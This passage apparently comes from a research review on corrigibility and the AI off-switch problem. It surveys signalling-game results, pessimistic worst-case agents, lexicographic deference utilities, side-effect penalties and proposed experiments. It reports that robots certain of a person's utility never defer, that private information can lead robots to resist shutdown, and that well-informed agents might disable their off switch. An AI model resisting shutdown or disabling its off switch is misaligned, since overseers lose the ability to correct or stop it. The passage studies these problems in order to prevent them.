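Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, studied a robot that learns a person's utility from stated preferences, such as how much butter they like in a risotto, using a Gaussian process, a nonparametric prior over functions. They proved that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that is certain of the person's utility never finds it best to defer. If asking carries a penalty, this is true even when the person is rational. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that kept a full posterior sometimes did.

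This is a good reason to build systems that represent their own uncertainty, but uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that they will defer. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how the result depends on the prior and suggest looking for priors that favour deferring when the stakes are high.

Private information can also lead a robot to resist shutdown, even if it has the right goals, according to a result by Garber and others cited in *The Oversight Game* (2025). *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) reports that the same group found that giving the person more information can make the robot less willing to wait.

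Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are more optimistic. Their robot reads a person's moves as deliberate signals and can identify the person's goal in a single step. They proved that this approach gives the best possible result if each goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside for the person. However, every signal refers to a goal on the robot's list. If someone wanted a third block shape, a fully rational version of this robot would become certain of one of the two listed shapes, whichever signal the person gave. A robot that people can easily correct about listed goals may therefore be especially overconfident when the goal is not on the list.

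### Planning for the worst case

Another approach changes the decision rule so that an unlikely disaster still affects what the agent does. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent with a countable set of world-models that predict observations and rewards. The agent takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. It can also let a mentor choose the action, and is more likely to do so when the mentor might earn much more reward.

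Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as someone vacuuming while the baby is asleep. Cohen and Hutter proved a bound on the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time:

$$P(\text{agent never causes } E \text{ first}) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model. The proof compares the true model with one that is identical until $E$ happens and gives zero reward from then on. $c_E$ is the ratio of that second model's prior to the true model's prior. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.1 and $c_E$ is 0.001, setting β to 0.999999 keeps the risk below 1%.

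This caution doesn't fade with experience. The disaster model predicts every ordinary evening exactly as well as the true model does, so ordinary evenings never make it less probable relative to the true model. With a Dirichlet process, by contrast, each ordinary evening makes a new objective less probable. In Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, a model similar to the disaster model traps an agent in a bad policy, but here the disaster model protects people from events that the designers never described. In the long run, the agent also performs at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

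This approach has serious drawbacks. The agent is practical only with very simple sets of models, the true model must be in the set, and there is no guarantee of how quickly performance improves. The agent also avoids good events that are unprecedented. If a resident once vacuumed during a nap, the theorem no longer applies, because there is a precedent. Since the agent learns from observed rewards, the household would have to supply ratings that reflect what its members care about.

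Applying the worst case directly to a Dirichlet process over objectives could easily go wrong. If the novelty probability is 0.001, a threshold of 0.99 can leave out the unforeseen objectives. But a rule that covered every reward function in a bell-shaped base measure would make any act that changed anything look arbitrarily bad, so the assistant would do nothing. Designers would have to decide which terrible possibilities to ignore. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

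### Deference and limits on side effects

Designers can also build in deference directly. Nayebi's agent has five utilities, which cover, from most to least important, waiting for the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, limiting side effects, and doing the task. They are weighted so that less important ones can't outweigh more important ones. The agent loses utility if it acts without permission, so it waits even when it is certain. Nayebi proved that this works exactly in a single-round game, and that the probability of failure stays bounded if the agent learns the utilities imperfectly.

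The drawback of this reliability is that the agent asks even when the answer is obvious. The person also has to give good answers. Nayebi shows that an agent can accept correction and still do harm on average. The guarantee of benefit assumes that shutting down isn't harmful on average, and that the person switches the agent off whenever that would be better than letting it continue.

The utility for side effects could protect some unforeseen objectives. It subtracts a penalty for changing how well the world serves a set of auxiliary goals:

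$$\text{penalty} = \frac1k \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big|\,E_b[u_i] - E_{b'}[u_i]\,\big|$$

Each of the $k$ auxiliary goals has a score $u_i$ between 0 and 1. The agent's beliefs about the world are $b$ before it acts and $b'$ afterwards. With ten auxiliary goals, an act that completely ruins one of them incurs a penalty of 0.1. If one of the goals is being able to find any document in the house, the penalty discourages the assistant from throwing out the papers, even if the assistant doesn't know why anyone would want them.

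Vacuuming outside the baby's room breaks nothing and leaves the off switch working, so the penalty may be close to zero unless an auxiliary goal depends on noise. The list of auxiliary goals can therefore omit the same thing as the list of objectives. The penalty also discourages improvements, because it counts changes in either direction. The penalty is still a sensible precaution. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete description of someone's preferences can cause unlimited losses, and identifies limiting an agent's impact as one theoretical solution.

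### Measuring what unforeseen wishes are like

The calculations about the old papers depend on how often new wishes appear and whether the assistant's past actions satisfy or violate them. Researchers could measure both by following household assistants for several years, asking residents to explain each complaint or compliment, and checking whether the assistant's model could have represented the reason. If reasons from outside the model became rare at about the rate a Dirichlet process predicts, that process's falling novelty probability would be justified. A slower decline would support a Pitman–Yor process. If residents cited such reasons against irreversible acts much more often than for them, a base measure with mean zero would be a mistake, and designers could use the data to choose a better one.

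A controlled experiment could then compare the decision rules. Researchers would give several agents the same model and records, and hide the same objective from all of them. Some agents would maximise expected reward, with or without a novelty probability and with or without the option of asking questions. Others would plan for the worst case or penalise side effects. The researchers would count harmful irreversible acts and unnecessary questions after 20 records and after 1,000. With a zero-mean base measure, the novelty probability should prevent harm only when the agent can ask, and it should prevent much less harm after 1,000 records than after 20.

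The researchers would test the argument about fully updated deference by letting some agents watch people for longer before the agents decide whether to disable the off switch. If those agents disabled it more often even when the hidden objective made shutdown the better choice, the critics' concern would be justified.
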